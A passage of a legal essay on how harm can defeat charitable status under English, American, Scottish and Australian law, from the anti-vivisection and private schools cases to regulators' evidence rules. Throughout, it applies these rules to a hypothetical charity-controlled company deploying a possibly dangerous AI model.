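# When harm defeats charitable status: English detriment law, the American public policy doctrine and risky AI deployment

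## What makes a body charitable, and the ways harm can undo it

England, the United States and other common-law countries give charitable status to bodies whose purposes benefit the public. The status brings tax relief and several other privileges. Because public benefit is the reason for these privileges, harm to the public can be a reason to refuse them. Judges and regulators have developed several ways to refuse them on this ground, mostly in disputes about schools, religious bodies and animal experiments.

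Suppose a charity controls a company, as a non-profit foundation controls OpenAI. The company is about to deploy a new AI model. Some of its staff think the model might cause a catastrophe, and others disagree. The deployment breaks no law, nobody has yet come to harm, and the charity's founding document commits it to an aim that sounds admirable, such as making AI benefit humanity. Whether the danger affects the parent's charitable status depends on what "charity" means in law, who decides, and what kind of objection the danger supports.

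### What the status brings

Much of the modern English law on charitable status comes from the Upper Tribunal's *The Independent Schools Council v The Charity Commission for England and Wales* (2011), a case about fee-charging private schools. The judges warned that the legal meaning of "charity" only partly matches the everyday one. Charitable status lets a trust last for ever, which a private trust cannot do. A charity also pays less tax, and its good name helps it raise money. In exchange, it accepts regulation, and the Attorney General, the government's chief law officer, may intervene in its affairs. The Independent Schools Council, whose members included roughly 980 charitable schools, once estimated its schools' tax advantage at about £88 million a year.

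American charitable trusts enjoy similar privileges. Leventhal (1971) described several of them in *Green v. Connally*, a judgment on tax exemption for whites-only private schools in Mississippi. The people who will benefit need not be identifiable when the trust begins. If circumstances change, a court can redirect the property to a similar purpose under the doctrine of cy-près. A public official, traditionally the state attorney general, enforces the trust, because there may be no particular beneficiary to go to court. By contrast, a trust to put up a monument or look after a grave has an honourable aim, but the community gains too little for an official to spend time on it, and the person who receives the money may decline to carry out the wish.

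Leventhal took his justification for these privileges from a standard treatise on trusts, which held that they burden the community and that the charity's benefits must more than offset that burden. "Detriment" here means the burden of the privileges, whereas English judges usually use the word for harm that flows from the charity's purpose. In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), Chief Justice Burger put the point in terms of tax, describing other taxpayers as "indirect and vicarious" donors to every exempt body. On that view, exempting a harmful body makes the public pay towards the harm.

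English judges have been less receptive to this argument. In *Dingle v Turner* (1972), Lord Cross suggested that tax privileges should affect whether a purpose counts as charitable. One colleague agreed, but three had doubts. The Upper Tribunal later shared those doubts but did not settle the question.

### The English definition

Under section 1 of the Charities Act 2011, a charity is an institution "established for charitable purposes only" and subject to the control of the High Court. Because of the word "only", a body with one charitable purpose and one non-charitable purpose is not a charity.

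Under section 2, a charitable purpose must fall within a statutory list and be for the public benefit. The list, in section 3, has thirteen entries, including the relief of poverty, education, religion, "the advancement of health or the saving of lives", science, human rights and environmental protection. The last entry admits purposes analogous to those the law already recognises. An AI charity would most naturally point to education, science or the saving of lives, and fitting within the list is seldom the difficult part of qualifying.

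The harder condition is public benefit, and here the Act gives little help. Section 4 forbids any presumption that a purpose of a particular description is for the public benefit, then refers the reader back to the case law for what the phrase means. The judges have never tried to define it comprehensively. As the Upper Tribunal remarked, the old cases supply examples of purposes that pass or fail, and one has to reason from those. The Charity Commission's *Public benefit* (2013), an analysis of the case law, divides the requirement into two aspects:

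- **The benefit aspect.** The purpose must be beneficial, and any detriment or harm that results from it must not outweigh the benefit.
- **The public aspect.** The purpose must benefit the public in general or a sufficient section of it, and any private gain must be no more than incidental.

A trust can satisfy one of these aspects and fail the other. In *Oppenheim v Tobacco Securities Trust* (1951), the money was for educating the children of people who worked, or had worked, for certain companies. Nobody disputed the benefit of education, but the trust failed because a group defined by its employer was too private to count as a section of the public. Harm is considered under the benefit aspect, so a body that offers its product to the whole world satisfies the public aspect but must still show that what it offers does more good than harm.

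It is debatable how much the ban on presumptions changed. The Upper Tribunal thought lawyers were wrong to believe, as they long had, that the courts presumed education, religion and the relief of poverty to be beneficial. In its view, a judge would start with a predisposition in favour of, say, an ordinary school, but would drop it if the terms of the gift gave cause for doubt. The gift then needed evidence to support it.

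A purpose can also lose its charitable status as ideas of public benefit change and the courts follow, sometimes slowly. Lord Simonds, a senior judge of the 1940s, imagined a bequest to relieve the poor in a specified way that modern evidence showed to injure the community. He would have refused it charitable status, even though a court three hundred years earlier might have allowed it. Leventhal made the same point about American trusts, saying that even a reasonable founder's judgment does not bind later generations without review.

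### The American definition

In the United States, "charitable" has a federal meaning, which governs tax, and a meaning in each state's law, which governs the trust or corporation itself.

The federal text, section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code, covers bodies "organized and operated exclusively" for religious, charitable, scientific, literary or educational purposes, or for a few others, such as testing for public safety and preventing cruelty to children or animals. None of a body's net earnings may go to private shareholders or individuals. The body may not make lobbying a substantial part of its activities or take any part in election campaigns. These conditions include neither a general rule about harm nor an express requirement of public benefit.

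Both come from the meaning of the word "charitable". The Internal Revenue Service's regulation on *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific* and similar purposes (2019) uses the word in its "generally accepted legal sense", the sense judges have developed in the law of charitable trusts. The Supreme Court went further in *Bob Jones University* and held every exempt body to the common-law standard, including a school that had claimed exemption simply because it was educational.

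The regulation splits the statutory phrase into two tests. Under the organizational test, the body's articles must limit it to exempt purposes and dedicate its assets to them if it dissolves. Under the operational test, it must engage primarily in activities that accomplish those purposes, and it fails if more than an insubstantial part of its activities does not further them. An American body with faultless articles can therefore lose its exemption because of its activities, an important difference from England, where the definition of a charity concerns a body's purposes.

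State law is the older layer of American charity law. The American Law Institute, a body of judges and scholars that restates the common law, treats a purpose as charitable if achieving it is of enough social interest to justify devoting property to it in perpetuity. The IRS also interprets a body's articles under state law. But Leventhal held that a body that violates federal public policy cannot have the federal tax benefits, even if it qualifies for its state's special rules for charitable trusts.

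### Who decides

In England and Wales, the Charity Commission, the regulator that keeps the register of charities, usually makes the first decision on whether a body is charitable. A body must apply to register if its income will reach £5,000 a year or if it is a charitable incorporated organisation. The Commission also publishes guidance that trustees must have regard to. Its *Public benefit: an overview* (2013) states that this guidance is not itself the law and that individual decisions rest on the law as it applies to the facts of each case. HM Revenue and Customs handles tax matters.

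The tribunals and courts sit above the Commission, and the private schools case shows two ways of bringing a question before them. The Independent Schools Council sought judicial review to quash parts of the Commission's guidance. The Attorney General used a statutory power to refer questions of charity law about a hypothetical school to the tribunal. The Upper Tribunal heard both matters together. The Attorney General's power covers any rule of law relating to charities, so it could probably be used to refer questions about a hypothetical AI developer before anyone deploys a system or an accident happens.

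In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, first decides who qualifies for tax exemption. The courts review its decisions, and Congress can change the rule if it disagrees with the result. A body that loses its exemption can pay some of the tax and sue for a refund. Bob Jones University did this, suing for a refund of $21 in a case that reached the Supreme Court.

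State attorneys general and state courts oversee a charity's property and its adherence to its purposes. Rice University's charter and founding trust barred Black students, so when the university wanted to admit them in 1964, it had to sue the Attorney General of Texas. A jury found that the racial restriction made the founder's main aim, a first-class university, impracticable, and the court allowed the trustees to ignore the restriction. The IRS played no part in that decision, and a state attorney general cannot grant or withdraw a federal tax exemption.

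### Four routes from harm to loss of status

Lord Simonds touched on all four main objections in one passage of his speech in *National Anti-Vivisection Society*, the leading English case on weighing a charity's benefits against its harms. The objections overlap, but an objector has to show something different for each.

**The harm outweighs the benefit.** The imagined bequest for the poor is an example. Relieving poverty is lawful and popular, and the recipients would get the money, but the evidence shows that the chosen method leaves the community worse off. Under the English weighing test, the court accepts that there is a benefit and weighs the harm against it. This is the only one of the four that explicitly requires comparing the amount of benefit with the amount of harm.

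**The purpose or conduct is illegal.** Judges' favourite example is a school for pickpockets. However well it teaches, the skill is theft, so a court doesn't need to estimate how much its graduates will steal. In American tax law, the objection extends to substantial illegal activity by a body with a lawful purpose. The Supreme Court has not fully settled how far this goes. In a footnote to *Bob Jones University*, Chief Justice Burger left open whether a body that does benefit the public could lose its exemption because some of its activities violated a law or public policy.

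**A body can be denied charitable status if its purpose or conduct offends public policy.** The standard American case is a private school that refused Black pupils. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Public Policy Doctrine and 501(c)(3) Organizations* (2024), the IRS accepted in 1971 that federal law did not prohibit such a school from operating, but refused it tax exemption because Congress and the courts had clearly opposed racial discrimination in education. The doctrine can therefore apply to lawful conduct, at least in principle, though the IRS has seldom relied on it outside that field. Under English law, the Charity Commission similarly will not recognise a purpose carried out overseas if doing so would be contrary to United Kingdom public policy.

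**The benefit cannot be proved.** In *Re Hummeltenberg* (1923), a donor left money to train spiritualist mediums. The judge found no real evidence that the training would benefit the public, and he gave no weight to the donor's own belief that it would. He did not find that mediums were dangerous. Some benefits cannot be proved at all. In *Gilmour v Coats* (1949), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused charitable status to an enclosed order of nuns because no court could test whether their prayers helped the world. This objection does not require harm, but a serious possibility of harm may lead a judge to ask for evidence of a benefit that would otherwise be assumed.

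Lawyers have sorted these objections loosely, as the school for pickpockets shows. The Upper Tribunal thought the school would fail because it does not advance education in the legal sense. The Charity Commission accepted that it might be educational but rejected it for lack of public benefit, while Leventhal used it to illustrate public policy. The school fails on any of these grounds, but the choice of ground matters a good deal to a charity whose company is about to deploy a dangerous model. An objector who relies on illegality must find a law that the deployment breaks, and one who relies on public policy must find a settled official position against it. Weighing benefit against harm requires evidence about consequences that have not happened yet. Only the last objection puts the burden of proof on the charity, and a charity whose useful products are already in use would have some evidence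 to offer.

A body whose purpose fails on one of these grounds is not a charity, however carefully its managers run it. If the purpose is sound but the charity acts in breach of duty, it generally keeps its status, and the complaint is against its trustees. Under the Charity Commission's *Public benefit: rules for charities*, trustees must identify and minimise risks of harm to the public.

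## Weighing harm against benefit in English law

*National Anti-Vivisection Society v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1947) is the one full example of an English court weighing a purpose's harm against its benefit and refusing charitable status because the harm was greater. The case, decided by the House of Lords, concerned income tax on the investments of a society that wanted to abolish experiments on living animals. When the Upper Tribunal had to decide in 2011 whether to weigh the social effects of private schools, its judges knew of no other relevant authority. The English weighing test therefore rests largely on the 1947 speeches and the tribunal's reading of them.

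### The Society and the 1895 precedent

The Society began in 1875 under another name. According to Radan's *Antivivisection and Charity* (2013), its principal founder, Frances Power Cobbe, at first wanted the greatest possible protection for animals used in experiments. The next year Parliament passed the Cruelty to Animals Act, which allowed painful experiments only in pursuit of new physiological knowledge or knowledge useful for saving life or relieving suffering, and generally only by licensed experimenters on anaesthetised animals. Cobbe thought the Act gave scientists too much, and by November 1876 the Society was seeking a total ban on painful experiments. An 1897 resolution stated its object as awakening people's consciences and leading them "to call upon Parliament totally to suppress the practice of vivisection".

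The Society's move from protection to abolition put its charitable status in doubt. Judges had long accepted gifts to prevent cruelty to animals as charitable because, they said, kindness to animals improves human morals, which benefits the public. That benefit is rather indirect, and no court had asked anyone to prove it.

In *In re Foveaux* (1895), a woman had left money to two anti-vivisection societies, one of them this Society under its earlier name. Mr Justice Chitty upheld the gifts. He reasoned that if preventing cruelty to animals in general is charitable, so is preventing one form of it. Whether a painful experiment is cruel depends on whether the pain is justified, and reasonable people differ on that moral question. The societies meant to benefit the community by improving morals, and he thought the court did not have to decide whether the community would be better off if they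 succeeded. The court "stands neutral", he said, though he added that the societies might be near the border line.

Other judges followed Chitty for half a century, some reluctantly. The main doubter was Mr Justice Russell, the judge in the spiritualist mediums case, who insisted that a court must form its own opinion of public benefit on the evidence. Later, in the Court of Appeal in *Re Grove-Grady*, he suggested that anti-vivisection societies might no longer be charitable, given what people had since learned about the benefits of animal research.

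### The tax claim

In the tax year ending in April 1943, the Society had £2,876 of investment income. It claimed exemption under the Income Tax Act 1918 as a body "established for charitable purposes only", and the claim went to the Special Commissioners, who heard tax appeals. The Crown called distinguished witnesses to show how animal experiments had benefited medicine. The Society offered no evidence that its campaign benefited the public.

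The Commissioners thought the Crown had proved conclusively that a large amount of current medical and scientific knowledge came from experiments on living animals, that these experiments had produced many valuable cures and preventives, and that abolishing them would very seriously hinder the discovery of more. They were willing to assume, without express evidence, that the Society's campaign might improve public morals. Even so, they found that the damage to research, and through it to public health, far outweighed the moral gain. On balance, they held, the Society's object was "gravely injurious" to the public benefit.

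The Commissioners measured this damage by assuming that the Society would achieve its aim. Lord Normand, one of the five judges who later heard the case in the House of Lords, thought its immediate prospects of success negligible, so the harm being weighed had not happened and was not imminent. The Commissioners also concluded that the Society wanted to end all experiments on living animals, painful or not, an aim that would put more medicine at risk than a narrower one. Dr Fielding-Ould, editor of *The Animals' Defender*, told them that the Society opposed only experiments that caused pain, but they found this hard to reconcile with its literature and his own speeches.

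The Commissioners found all this but allowed the claim because they thought *Foveaux* bound them. Mr Justice Macnaghten reversed their decision. The Court of Appeal agreed with him in *Commissioners of Inland Revenue v. National Anti-Vivisection Society* (1945), over the dissent of its senior judge, Lord Greene. In July 1947 the House of Lords dismissed the Society's appeal by four to one.

### Whether consequences count

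The Society needed the Lords to disregard a finding of fact that was plainly against it. Its argument, as the Upper Tribunal later summarised it, started from the accepted idea that protecting animals produces a moral benefit. The Society said that a court cannot weigh a moral benefit against material ones such as cures, and should not choose between ethical outlooks. So once a judge has recognised the moral benefit, it argued, the purpose is charitable, and any disadvantages that follow from achieving it are irrelevant, even a proven loss of cures.

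The Attorney General replied that a court must consider the whole effect of a trust, moral and material together, and that the two kinds of benefit cannot be strictly separated. On this argument, a trust cannot be charitable if its consequences, weighed together, would injure the community.

Lord Wright began by saying that the court must decide whether a purpose is charitable, on all the material before it, and that a donor's good intentions cannot make it so. Chitty had therefore made a vital mistake in treating the intention to benefit the community as enough. Chitty also could not stay neutral about the benefit and still uphold the gift, Lord Wright said, because holding that the Society was a charity meant holding that it benefited the public. Lord Wright would overrule *Foveaux*.

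People compare moral and material benefits all the time in ordinary life, and statesmen do it constantly. But Lord Wright did not think it was fair to describe the dispute as a choice between the two. In his view, a scientist who causes pain in an experiment is carrying out a moral duty to mankind, and this duty is higher than that of the moralist who thinks only of the animals. He gave the example of William Harvey, who used deer from a royal park to study the circulation of the blood, and said that countless millions had benefited. If a regulated amount of pain to some hundreds of animals could spare millions of people incalculable suffering, he had no doubt that the moral choice was to allow it.

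This deals with the supposed gap between moral and material benefits by recognising moral value on both sides. But it commits the court to a view of how much an animal's suffering matters, the kind of choice between ethical outlooks that the Society had said judges should avoid.

Lord Wright rejected the argument that consequences are irrelevant. He thought it arbitrary and unreal to separate a change's direct results from its consequential ones. A court had to foresee or imagine "the whole complex of resulting circumstances" before it could say whether the change would benefit the community. In this case, as Radan quotes him, abolition meant "a positive and calamitous detriment of appalling magnitude", and the Society had only "a vague and problematical moral elevation" to set against it.

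He also suggested that a possible gain so vague and remote might not count as a benefit to humanity at all. For purposes outside the traditional categories of poverty, education and religion, he looked for a tangible and objective benefit, or at least an intangible one that enlightened opinion generally accepted. If the Society could not show such a benefit, the court could reach the same result without weighing benefit against harm.

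Lord Simonds, with whom Viscount Simon agreed, reasoned from the court's own role. A court of equity, which supervises trusts, takes a charitable trust under its care and administers it if necessary. He could not reconcile that role with a trust whose consequences would be "calamitous to the community". For centuries the courts had decided one by one which purposes were charitable, always asking whether they were for the public benefit, and the Crown had protected charities for the public's sake. Lord Simonds thought a rule that made judges ignore public harm was inconsistent with that system. He found it "a strange and bewildering idea" that a court must notice the Society's wish to elevate human character but ignore the injury.

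He accepted that judges should lean in a donor's favour when a purpose falls within a familiar category, and should not go out of their way to defeat a benevolent gift on doubtful evidence. His objection applied where the evidence showed that achieving the purpose would be "greatly to the public disadvantage".

In *Grove-Grady*, the Court of Appeal had refused charitable status to a refuge for wild animals of every kind. The Society's counsel said that case was different because the judges had found no benefit, and so had never needed to weigh benefit against harm. Lord Simonds answered that, on this view, a court that found even the slightest benefit would have to disregard any injury, however great. He also cited *Re Douglas*, an earlier case about the Society in which three appeal judges had expressly left its charitable status open. He could see no reason for their hesitation unless they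 thought the injury to the community had to be weighed.

In *Re Cranston*, an Irish case of 1898 about a vegetarian society, one judge had described vivisection as the practice of a few individuals, which caused the severest suffering and did very doubtful good. Lord Simonds said he might well have accepted the Society's claim if the Special Commissioners had made a similar finding. For him, the outcome depended on the evidence about medicine.

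### Lord Porter's dissent

Lord Porter would have allowed the claim, though he did not rely on the Society's argument that moral and material benefits cannot be compared. He accepted that people who try to cure illness are also pursuing a moral end, so the case was not really a conflict between moral and material benefits.

He objected to weighing harm against benefit. A gift for the protection of animals is ordinarily charitable, and he did not think it should lose that status because a tribunal had decided that it did more harm than good on the whole. He imagined a gift for a religious purpose that some witnesses called most beneficial and others called very harmful. If the court had to decide on the evidence, he could not see where it could stop short of deciding the whole dispute. He also could not see "any method of determining what preponderance of weight is to incline the scale".

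Lord Porter also read Russell's test differently from the majority. Russell had told judges to ask whether a gift "is or may be" for the public benefit. Lord Porter thought "or may be" would be pointless if the court had to weigh benefit against harm, and made better sense if it only had to ask whether the gift belonged to a class of things that benefit the public. Judges could still reject mere fads and purposes contrary to public policy. But in an old case about the writings of Joanna Southcott, a self-styled prophetess, the judge had said he would not refuse charitable status merely because he thought the opinions foolish.

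The problem with this approach, as Lord Simonds pointed out, is that once a purpose belongs to the right class, no amount of proven harm counts against it unless the harm also amounts to illegality or a breach of public policy. Lord Porter's question about the scale for weighing harm against benefit is harder to dismiss, but the majority did not really have to answer it. The Upper Tribunal later observed that there was no real competition in 1947, because one side far outweighed the other. Neither Lord Wright nor Lord Simonds offered a scale for closer cases.

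### The political purpose

The Society also lost on a ground that the lower courts had barely discussed. In *Bowman v Secular Society* (1917), Lord Parker had said that a trust for political objects cannot be charitable, because judges have "no means of judging" whether a new law would do the public good or harm. Any purpose of changing the law is political in this sense, even if the political parties agree about it. The Society's main object was to have the 1876 Act repealed and replaced by a complete ban. Lord Simonds thought it could hardly abolish vivisection in any other way, since words like "abolition" and "suppression" imply compulsion, which only Parliament could supply. Lord Wright added that the Society was free to campaign by any lawful means, but that exempting it from income tax would amount to a state subsidy.

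Lord Porter dissented on this too. He would have called an object "political" only if it could not be achieved without changing the law. Otherwise, he said, the campaigns against slavery and against sending boys up chimneys would have been charitable while their supporters relied on persuasion, but not once they asked for a statute. The Society could also succeed by persuading everyone to give up animal experiments, however unlikely that was.

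Lord Normand, in the majority, drew the line according to a body's main purpose. A society for preventing cruelty to animals may press for new laws about field sports as one of several means and still be a charity, but it loses that status if legislation becomes its main purpose. The distinction survives in English law, so the political-purpose rule would apply to a body set up to obtain a statutory ban on dangerous AI systems, but not to one set up to build them.

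Either ground was enough to defeat the Society. A body is not charitable if even one of its main purposes is political, so the Lords could have dismissed the appeal without weighing harm against benefit. But Lord Wright presented the two grounds as essentially different reasons for the claim to fail, and Lord Simonds called the weighing question "fundamental" and hoped the decision would be a landmark. When an English court rests a decision on two independent grounds, later courts ordinarily treat both as binding. The Upper Tribunal read the case as clear authority that a court must sometimes do this weighing.

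The two grounds are hard to reconcile. If judges cannot tell whether a change in the law would benefit the public, it is odd that the same judges found this particular change calamitous. Mr Justice Lewison noticed the difficulty in *Hanchett-Stamford v Attorney General & Ors* (2008), a High Court case about a league that had campaigned since 1914 to ban performing animals. By 2008 the league had one surviving member, a large house in Devon and £1.77 million in shares. Lewison thought Lord Parker's explanation might be "too dogmatic", because the House of Lords had in fact evaluated the arguments for and against abolition.

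He considered two other explanations for the rule. One was that the law would stultify itself if it declared that changing it would benefit the public. The other, which he found the most persuasive, was that judges who approved such trusts would be intruding on Parliament's role. This last explanation makes the two halves of the 1947 decision easier to reconcile, because a judge may be able to see that a change would be harmful and still have no authority to endorse a campaign for a change that looks beneficial.

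Lewison nevertheless declined to weigh harm against benefit himself. The surviving member's lawyer argued that public attitudes to animals had changed since the 1940s, but offered no evidence. Lewison also said that weighing the pros and cons of banning all performing animals would involve a kind of value judgment that is inappropriate for judges. Three years later the Upper Tribunal made the same concern part of the test.

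### The private schools ruling

The Education Review Group told the tribunal that private schools do social harm by taking able pupils away from state schools and putting up barriers to social mobility. Everyone accepted that ordinary schooling benefits the public, but the group argued that the harm of providing it for fees could outweigh that benefit.

The Upper Tribunal was reluctant to decide whether the private sector as a whole was harmful and then balance the harm against the good. This seemed to the judges an essentially political exercise, and it would take something closer to a public inquiry than a hearing of a few days. They said they would conclude it was necessary only if authority compelled them to, and then turned to the 1947 case to see whether it did.

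The judges concluded that, for every category of charity, a court has to balance benefit and disadvantage whenever someone alleges detriment and supports the allegation with evidence. The Anti-Vivisection Society had belonged to the residual category of purposes beneficial to the community, but the judges saw no reason in principle to treat education or religion differently.

An objector needs a "clear case" to show that an ordinarily charitable purpose fails to be charitable because of its consequences for society. The court gives great weight to such a purpose, and little to the alleged disadvantages until they have been clearly demonstrated. Those who want to change the status quo therefore face "a considerable burden". If they make out a clear case, the institution is not, or is no longer, a charity.

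The judges spoke of a burden on objectors, but a few paragraphs later they said that the alleged charity must establish its status, and that a tribunal will hardly ever have to decide the question on the burden of proof. These remarks are compatible if the burden on objectors is practical, meaning that judges start out in favour of an ordinary school and only strong evidence will change their minds. An institution with a more unusual purpose would start from a weaker position.

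The clear-case standard partly addresses Lord Porter's warning about the weight needed to tip the scale, which the judges thought it particularly important to remember. They asked for a harm so plain that the exact weight needed would hardly matter, and did not try to specify it. The test therefore works in extreme cases, but it gives little guidance where a serious harm and a serious benefit are both well proved.

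The judges also limited what a tribunal can weigh. They said that even if an objector clearly demonstrates a disadvantage, a tribunal may be unable to balance it against the benefits, especially if both depend on "value judgments influenced by social and political agendas". They did not believe that the House of Lords had that sort of dispute in mind in 1947.

This distinction is less clear than it sounds. Lord Wright had ranked human health above animal suffering, and the Society's members would certainly have called that a value judgment. The state of the facts separates the two cases more convincingly. In 1947 the Commissioners had made firm findings about medicine, and almost nobody thinks the loss of cures is good. In 2011 the parties disagreed about what private schools do to society and what the state should do in response. Mass death from an AI system would resemble the loss of cures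 in that hardly anyone disputes it would be bad, but there would be a dispute about whether it will happen.

### One institution among many

On one argument before the tribunal, the question was whether a particular school's purposes were for the public benefit, and no single school could be blamed if private education as a whole divided society. Accepting this argument would have protected the schools from the whole inquiry.

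The judges rejected it. They said that a school's purposes cannot be assessed in isolation from society, and that if a school is one of many that collectively bring harm, it "cannot deny responsibility for its part in the harm". Otherwise a large harm could fall outside the test just because many institutions shared in causing it.

The judges added that a tribunal would still have to find out whether the particular school was carrying out its objects in a way that contributed to the harm. This condition helps the individual institution, since a school that shared its facilities and took many pupils on full bursaries might contribute little or nothing. Because this further inquiry would be needed, the judges were even less willing to begin the balancing exercise. On this reasoning, an AI developer controlled by a charity could not defend itself merely by blaming the industry as a whole, but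 an objector would need evidence of that developer's own part in the danger, not just general evidence about AI.

### Why the evidence against the schools failed

The Education Review Group's material came "nowhere near" establishing the harm clearly. It consisted of the views of educationalists who drew on research to support their conclusions. The judges took them to be experts in their fields, but thought the material had only begun to address what a tribunal would need to examine.

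On the other side, the Independent Schools Council doubted that state schools could take in another 440,000 or so pupils if every private school closed. It also suggested that pupils move between the two sectors more than people suppose, although the judges pointed out that it gave no figures. In a full hearing, witnesses would disagree about whether private schools impair or promote social mobility. Even if they agreed about the research, they would disagree about its implications for policy.

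The group might have lost even with better evidence. The judges called its written argument powerful, but also "a manifesto as much as anything", and said that the issues it raised had to be resolved politically. They suggested that no tribunal should decide those issues for any particular school. The schools therefore passed this part of the public benefit test, and the next question was whether people who can pay fees are a sufficient section of the public.

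The ruling is a limited precedent because the judges confined it to educational charities, though they accepted that their analysis might have wider implications. Synge (2012), in *Independent Schools Council v Charity Commission for England and Wales*, argued that the tribunal had introduced a third sense of public benefit, and that its rationale for doing so was circular and informed more by policy than by law. The tribunal had worked with two senses, benefit and publicness, but had also remarked that the need to include the poor might be separate from both. If Synge meant this as the third sense, the criticism applies more to the treatment of fees than to the clear-case standard.

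### Whether the 1947 decision still stands

Radan, writing about Australian law, asked whether a court today would decide the Anti-Vivisection case the same way, and considered the two grounds separately.

Australia has largely abandoned the political ground for refusing charitable status. In *Aid/Watch* (2010), a majority of the High Court held that an organisation campaigning for more effective foreign aid was charitable, because lawful public debate about the relief of poverty itself benefits the community. The majority declined to apply the broad English exclusion of political objects. Radan thought an Australian court would therefore be unlikely to reject the Society simply for wanting to change the law. *Aid/Watch* does not help the Society in England, where Lewison had applied the old rule only two years earlier.

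On the weighing ground, Radan collected evidence that animal research is less useful than Lord Wright believed. One writer he cites reported that 92 per cent of new drugs that pass the preclinical stage, where animal tests are routine, never reach the market because they prove unsafe or ineffective in people. Another described Opren, an anti-rheumatic drug that killed 76 people in Britain after seven years of animal research had suggested it was safe. In 2011 the American Institute of Medicine found that newer methods had made research on chimpanzees largely unnecessary. A ten-year study published in 2013 concluded that mice were a very poor guide to certain inflammatory diseases in humans.

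This evidence weakens Lord Wright's description of the benefits of vivisection as "immense and incalculable", but it does not reverse the finding. A high failure rate among new drugs shows that animal tests predict human reactions badly, but medicine could still lose a great deal without them, because the drugs that succeeded were also tested on animals. One of the critical studies that Radan relies on expressly denied that animal experiments had been worthless. Radan himself found it difficult to predict whether a court would see the "radical" change of circumstances that Lord Simonds had required before a purpose could change its status.

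The Upper Tribunal's ruling may help the Society more than the new science does. If an objector must make out a clear case, the Society might need to show only that informed people now seriously disagree about the value of animal research and about how much animal suffering should count, not that the research is useless. Parliament has also expressly listed the advancement of animal welfare as a charitable purpose since 2006, so it would presumably receive the great weight that the tribunal gives to such purposes. On this reading, the 1947 decision remains good authority for weighing harm, but a tribunal applying the modern standard to today's evidence might hesitate to reach the same result.

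Radan saw a further danger for the Society. Courts have always presumed that kindness to animals improves human morals, but no one has proved it. A judge who required proof would find no benefit to weigh against the harm, and the Society would fail however little its success would harm medicine. Every other charity for the prevention of cruelty to animals would fail too, and Radan seriously doubted that the courts would accept that. He advised anti-vivisection groups not to challenge the precedent and instead to split in two, with one organisation campaigning for a ban and another developing research methods that do not use animals.

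## What counts as harm and how it must be proved

In 1947 the House of Lords had firm findings of fact. Charity regulators usually have to work from unproven allegations, such as complaints from former members or worries about what a body may do next. They have to decide whether the alleged harm is the kind that counts, how likely it must be, and how much evidence is enough. In England the answers come mainly from the Charity Commission's guidance and decisions. Scotland and Australia have statutory tests, and the three countries' wording differs most on how likely the harm must be.

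### Which harms count

The Parliament of Australia's *Charities Bill 2013 Explanatory Memorandum* (2013), the official commentary on the bill that became the country's charity statute, lists examples of harm, including damage to physical or mental health, damage to the environment, encouraging violence or hatred, and illegal activities such as vandalism or restricting people's freedom. According to the memorandum, a charitable purpose "cannot be harmful on balance".

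Scottish law uses the word "disbenefit", which the Office of the Scottish Charity Regulator (OSCR) takes to mean the same as detriment or harm. One fairly mild example in OSCR's *Disbenefit* (2025) is a new community centre in the countryside that is bad for the local environment. OSCR does not count a body's mere failure to do good, the fact that some people disagree with its work, or general opinions about a whole type of organisation, such as fee-charging schools. The last exclusion is close to the Upper Tribunal's attitude to critics of those schools in England.

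The harm must fall on the public or a section of it. If a charity's work lowers the value of a neighbour's house, OSCR ignores the loss because it affects only a private interest. But the harm need not affect many people. OSCR has counted danger to cancer patients and to children in orphanages as harm to the public, and the Australian statute expressly covers detriment to a section of the public. A catastrophe would meet this condition, so the dispute would be about cause and likelihood.

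### The Charity Commission's evidence rule

In its PB1 guidance, the Charity Commission says it takes harm into account where it is "reasonable to expect" that the individual organisation's purpose will cause it. It decides this on evidence, not personal views. An objector therefore doesn't have to wait until somebody is hurt, but must show more than a conceivable harm.

If a benefit is "obvious and commonly recognised", the Commission says there is "an even greater need" for the evidence of harm to be "clear and substantial". Its example of a purpose so clearly beneficial that the trustees need not prove the benefit is emergency aid after a natural disaster. A body offering a therapy, by contrast, may have to show that the therapy heals. It would take stronger evidence to show that the disaster charity does more harm than good than to show the same of the therapy body. This is roughly the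 Upper Tribunal's "clear case" standard, restated for trustees.

The Commission also considers each purpose on its own, and the benefit of one cannot make up for a lack of benefit in another. For example, a foundation with two separate purposes, funding hospitals and developing AI, could not offset harm from the AI with the good done by the hospitals.

The Charity Commission's *Public benefit consultation* (2013) lists "Clarify 'harm'" among the requests from people who responded to the draft guidance. Murdoch, in *Charity law update*, a commentary for solicitors, thought the finished guidance was much clearer in general, but not about harm. He could not tell what "outweigh" would mean in practice, because the harm is likely to differ greatly from the benefit in kind and amount. Any comparison would be subjective and controversial. Lord Porter had made much the same objection in 1947.

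Murdoch also noticed the awkward implication that, if an obvious benefit calls for especially clear evidence of harm, a less obvious benefit may call for less clear evidence. He gave the example of a religious purpose, whose benefits a secular observer might not see. Would modest or even disputed evidence of harm be enough to put its charitable status in question?

Part of the trouble is that "clear and substantial" combines the quality of the evidence with the size of the harm, though a small harm can be well proved and an enormous one only suspected. It makes sense that a slight harm can outweigh a slight benefit, but it doesn't follow that the proof of that harm can be poor. The Charity Commission takes the view in its *Analysis of the law relating to public benefit* (2013) that the quality of evidence needed to show public benefit depends on the circumstances of the case. This lets it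 ask for more or less proof, but leaves an objector unsure how much to bring.

### Disbenefit in Scotland

Section 8 of the *Charities and Trustee Investment (Scotland) Act 2005* requires a comparison between the benefit that the public gains, or is likely to gain, from a body exercising its functions and any resulting "disbenefit incurred or likely to be incurred by the public". Any private benefit, such as a benefit to the body's members, is weighed alongside the disbenefit. As in England, nobody may presume that a particular purpose benefits the public. Northern Ireland has a similar comparison, and *Part 1* (2008) of the notes to its charity statute uses the word "detriment" to describe it.

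Scottish law applies "likely" to both benefit and harm, so predicted harm can be weighed against predicted benefit. A body that relies on the good it will do in future has little ground to object if the regulator also considers its future harm.

The words about functions matter just as much. OSCR examines what a body does or intends to do and looks at the overall picture, so a dangerous method can defeat an application even if the purpose is admirable. OSCR also treats any unlawful conduct arising from a body's activities as disbenefit. Some disbenefit does not in itself put charitable status in doubt, since most useful activities have some bad effects.

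OSCR requires evidence of "actual or likely" harm. It must be possible to identify and describe the harm, and there must be clear evidence that the body's activities cause it. OSCR gives two refusals as examples of how it applies these conditions.

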